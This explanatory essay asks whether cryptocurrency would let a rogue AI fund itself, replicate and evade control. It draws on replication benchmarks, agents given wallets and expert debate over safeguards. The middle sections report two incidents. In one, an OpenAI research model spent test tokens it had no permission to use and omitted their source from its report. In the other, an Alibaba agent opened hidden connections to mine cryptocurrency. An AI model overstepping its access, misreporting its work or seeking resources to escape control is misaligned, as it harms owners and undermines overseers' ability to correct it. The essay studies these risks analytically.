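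Stealing cryptocurrency may suit an AI better than freelance work. Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* that an OpenAI model drained funds from smart contracts known to have flaws 72% of the time in tests. Outside a test, an AI would have to find the flaw before the owners or rival attackers did. Even so, software can commit this crime from start to finish without a helper, and it can hold the proceeds itself.

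For a rogue AI, cryptocurrency changes V as well as f and s, because an AI that stole from a bank would need somebody's account to receive the money.

### Tests of replication

RepliBench divides replication into four abilities: copying the AI's own model out of a secure system, getting money or computing power, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The UK government's AI Security Institute simulated the outside services, so no model dealt with a real bank. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 tests. That number fell to nine on the hardest versions.

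In simulations, the models also had some success at persuading people to give them money. But the models failed the identity check, so the institute concluded that they would struggle to use traditional finance without "human enablers".

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of these tests over time. The best model of early 2023 passed less than 5%, while two models passed more than 60% by summer 2025. They did best at simplified tasks that involved getting money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. Money was therefore one of the smaller obstacles, at least in these tests, and easier payment wouldn't have removed the larger ones.

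High scores on separate tests are also weak evidence that an AI could complete the whole process. If an AI had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Retrying would raise that figure, while real security staff would presumably lower it. The institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

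*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of whether AI models can copy themselves and calls the evidence speculative and conflicting. Pan and colleagues found that models could make a working copy of themselves, though Allen and colleagues say they did so only on the same machine. The review counts the other study, RepliBench, as weak evidence against the ability to replicate. Neither study shows an AI getting resources, avoiding detection and continuing to copy itself without human help.

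*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) tests the financial part with much simpler agents. A person starts the first server program, which is meant to buy more servers with bitcoin and copy itself onto them. Each copy inherits economic settings that control how it behaves. The researchers ran the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace for servers, and described this as a step before live use. A program evidently doesn't need much intelligence to pay for hosting. But a replica contains only the obstacles its builders put in, which may not have included suspicious hosting companies.

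### Wallets that people gave to AI systems

Many AI systems already control real cryptocurrency with permission. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account. According to Marino and Juels, people gave it a wallet containing a joke token, and it promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million. Its success depended on an audience and a lucky period in the market, so it's weak evidence that AI systems in general can earn money. Qu and colleagues say that most such agents depend on issuing joke tokens, which makes their income fragile.

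Other agents have lost money. Marino and Juels describe one called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip somebody about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Nobody could reverse the payment.

Another agent, AIxbt, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. Marino and Juels say an attacker tricked it with a planted instruction. But Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes someone connected with the project as saying the attacker got into a dashboard and queued the payments there. The agent's account first said it had been "baited" and later stopped saying so. If the dashboard explanation is right, this was an ordinary hack of the people running the agent. Either way, an AI with a wallet is a target for thieves, and a rogue AI couldn't report the theft to the police.

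Authorised use seems to be growing. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that link AI systems to financial tools. From December 2024 to July 2025, a rising share of new ones let the AI carry out transactions, including cryptocurrency transfers, instead of only reading data. The institute didn't check whether the connectors worked as advertised.

All of these agents got wallets without having to escape anyone's control. Allen and colleagues warn against confusing automation with autonomy. An agent with a wallet can pay without asking a person to approve each payment, but its operator can still switch off the server it runs on.

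### Taking money without permission

The 2026 incident that comes closest to an AI stealing money involved tokens with no value. On 26 June, a research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a cryptocurrency trading program during internal training. It had to put smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, and pay a small fee in test tokens. OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend from any account it found, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*.

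The model first tried to get free test tokens, which developers can normally request, but failed (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*). It then searched 362 addresses whose keys anyone could derive from public information, found one with enough tokens, and spent some of them. In its written reasoning, the model asked whether this was ethical and decided that the tokens were "effectively abandoned" (Tom's Guide, *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*). It left the source of the tokens out of its final report.

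This model wasn't a rogue AI in the sense used here, because it was trying to finish a task OpenAI had given it. But it took funds as a means to another goal, and many researchers expect AIs to seek money for that kind of reason. It's less clear how the model would have treated tokens with real value, since one of its stated reasons was that these were worthless.

Cryptocurrency made the act easy because the model needed only a key and faced no identity check. The public ledger didn't help much with detection. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, while reviewing the activity of older models.

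Marino and Juels report an earlier case in which an agent being developed by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Mining means earning new coins by doing computing work for a blockchain, so the agent was turning its developer's computing power into money. An AI that wants computing power has little reason to make that trade unless it expects to lose the machines it is using. But mining does let it earn cryptocurrency without a customer, a victim or a bank.

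### What researchers expect

Marino and Juels consider an AI's access to cryptocurrency dangerous in itself. They argue that nobody can stop or reverse the payments, that it's hard to tell who or what made them, and that smart contracts make it easier for an AI to find accomplices. They think ordinary money doesn't create the same risks. Qu and colleagues go further and call cryptocurrency wallets a "necessary primitive", or basic building block, for an AI that wants to support itself across borders.

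These arguments are strongest for bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet, and weaker for the stablecoins that agents mostly use. "Necessary" also seems too strong, since a human helper or a misused account would be enough for some purposes. Juels has commercial ties to the field as chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which supplies outside data to blockchains. He also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, who are more sceptical about what a wallet adds.

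Others expect AI systems to rely on people and banks. Allen and colleagues point out that software can already make automated payments through ordinary finance without a blockchain, though they don't predict what a rogue AI would do. Bank money also buys far more than cryptocurrency does, including computing power from companies that ask for a payment card and a name.

Cryptocurrency's advantage over banks for a rogue AI could shrink as AI improves. When the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, it expected later models to do much better on the benchmark's identity check. If AI systems learn to pass for people, they will find banks easier to use and have less need for cryptocurrency, even as rogue AI becomes more dangerous. Relying on human helpers to get access to banks remains risky, because any of them can steal the money or go to the police.

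A more optimistic view is that existing controls will be enough. Exchanges check their customers, stablecoin issuers freeze tokens, investigators trace payments, and cloud companies can close accounts. Marino and Juels accept that these controls reduce the danger. Qu and colleagues reply that an AI could spread itself across several companies and countries, so central control would make such systems rarer but not eliminate them, and even a few could do a lot of harm.

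The criminal record gives limited support to the optimists. European authorities froze only about 2% of criminal proceeds, and investigators could trace most of the money stolen from Bybit but froze very little of it. But a rogue AI, unlike a human criminal, needs a data centre to survive. A hosting company can stop a copy of the AI by switching off its server, even if nobody finds its money. We can't learn from the history of money laundering how well that would work against many copies.

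Authorities may also have trouble finding somebody to hold responsible. According to Allen and colleagues, American financial rules apply mainly where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money, and prosecutions over services such as Tornado Cash depend on identifying the people who operate them. An AI that held its own keys and paid other software directly might never use an exchange, and it might not have an operator. Qu and colleagues instead suggest requiring that courts be able to freeze or seize the AI's money. That would be feasible for stablecoins, but a court order can't move bitcoin if only the AI has the key.
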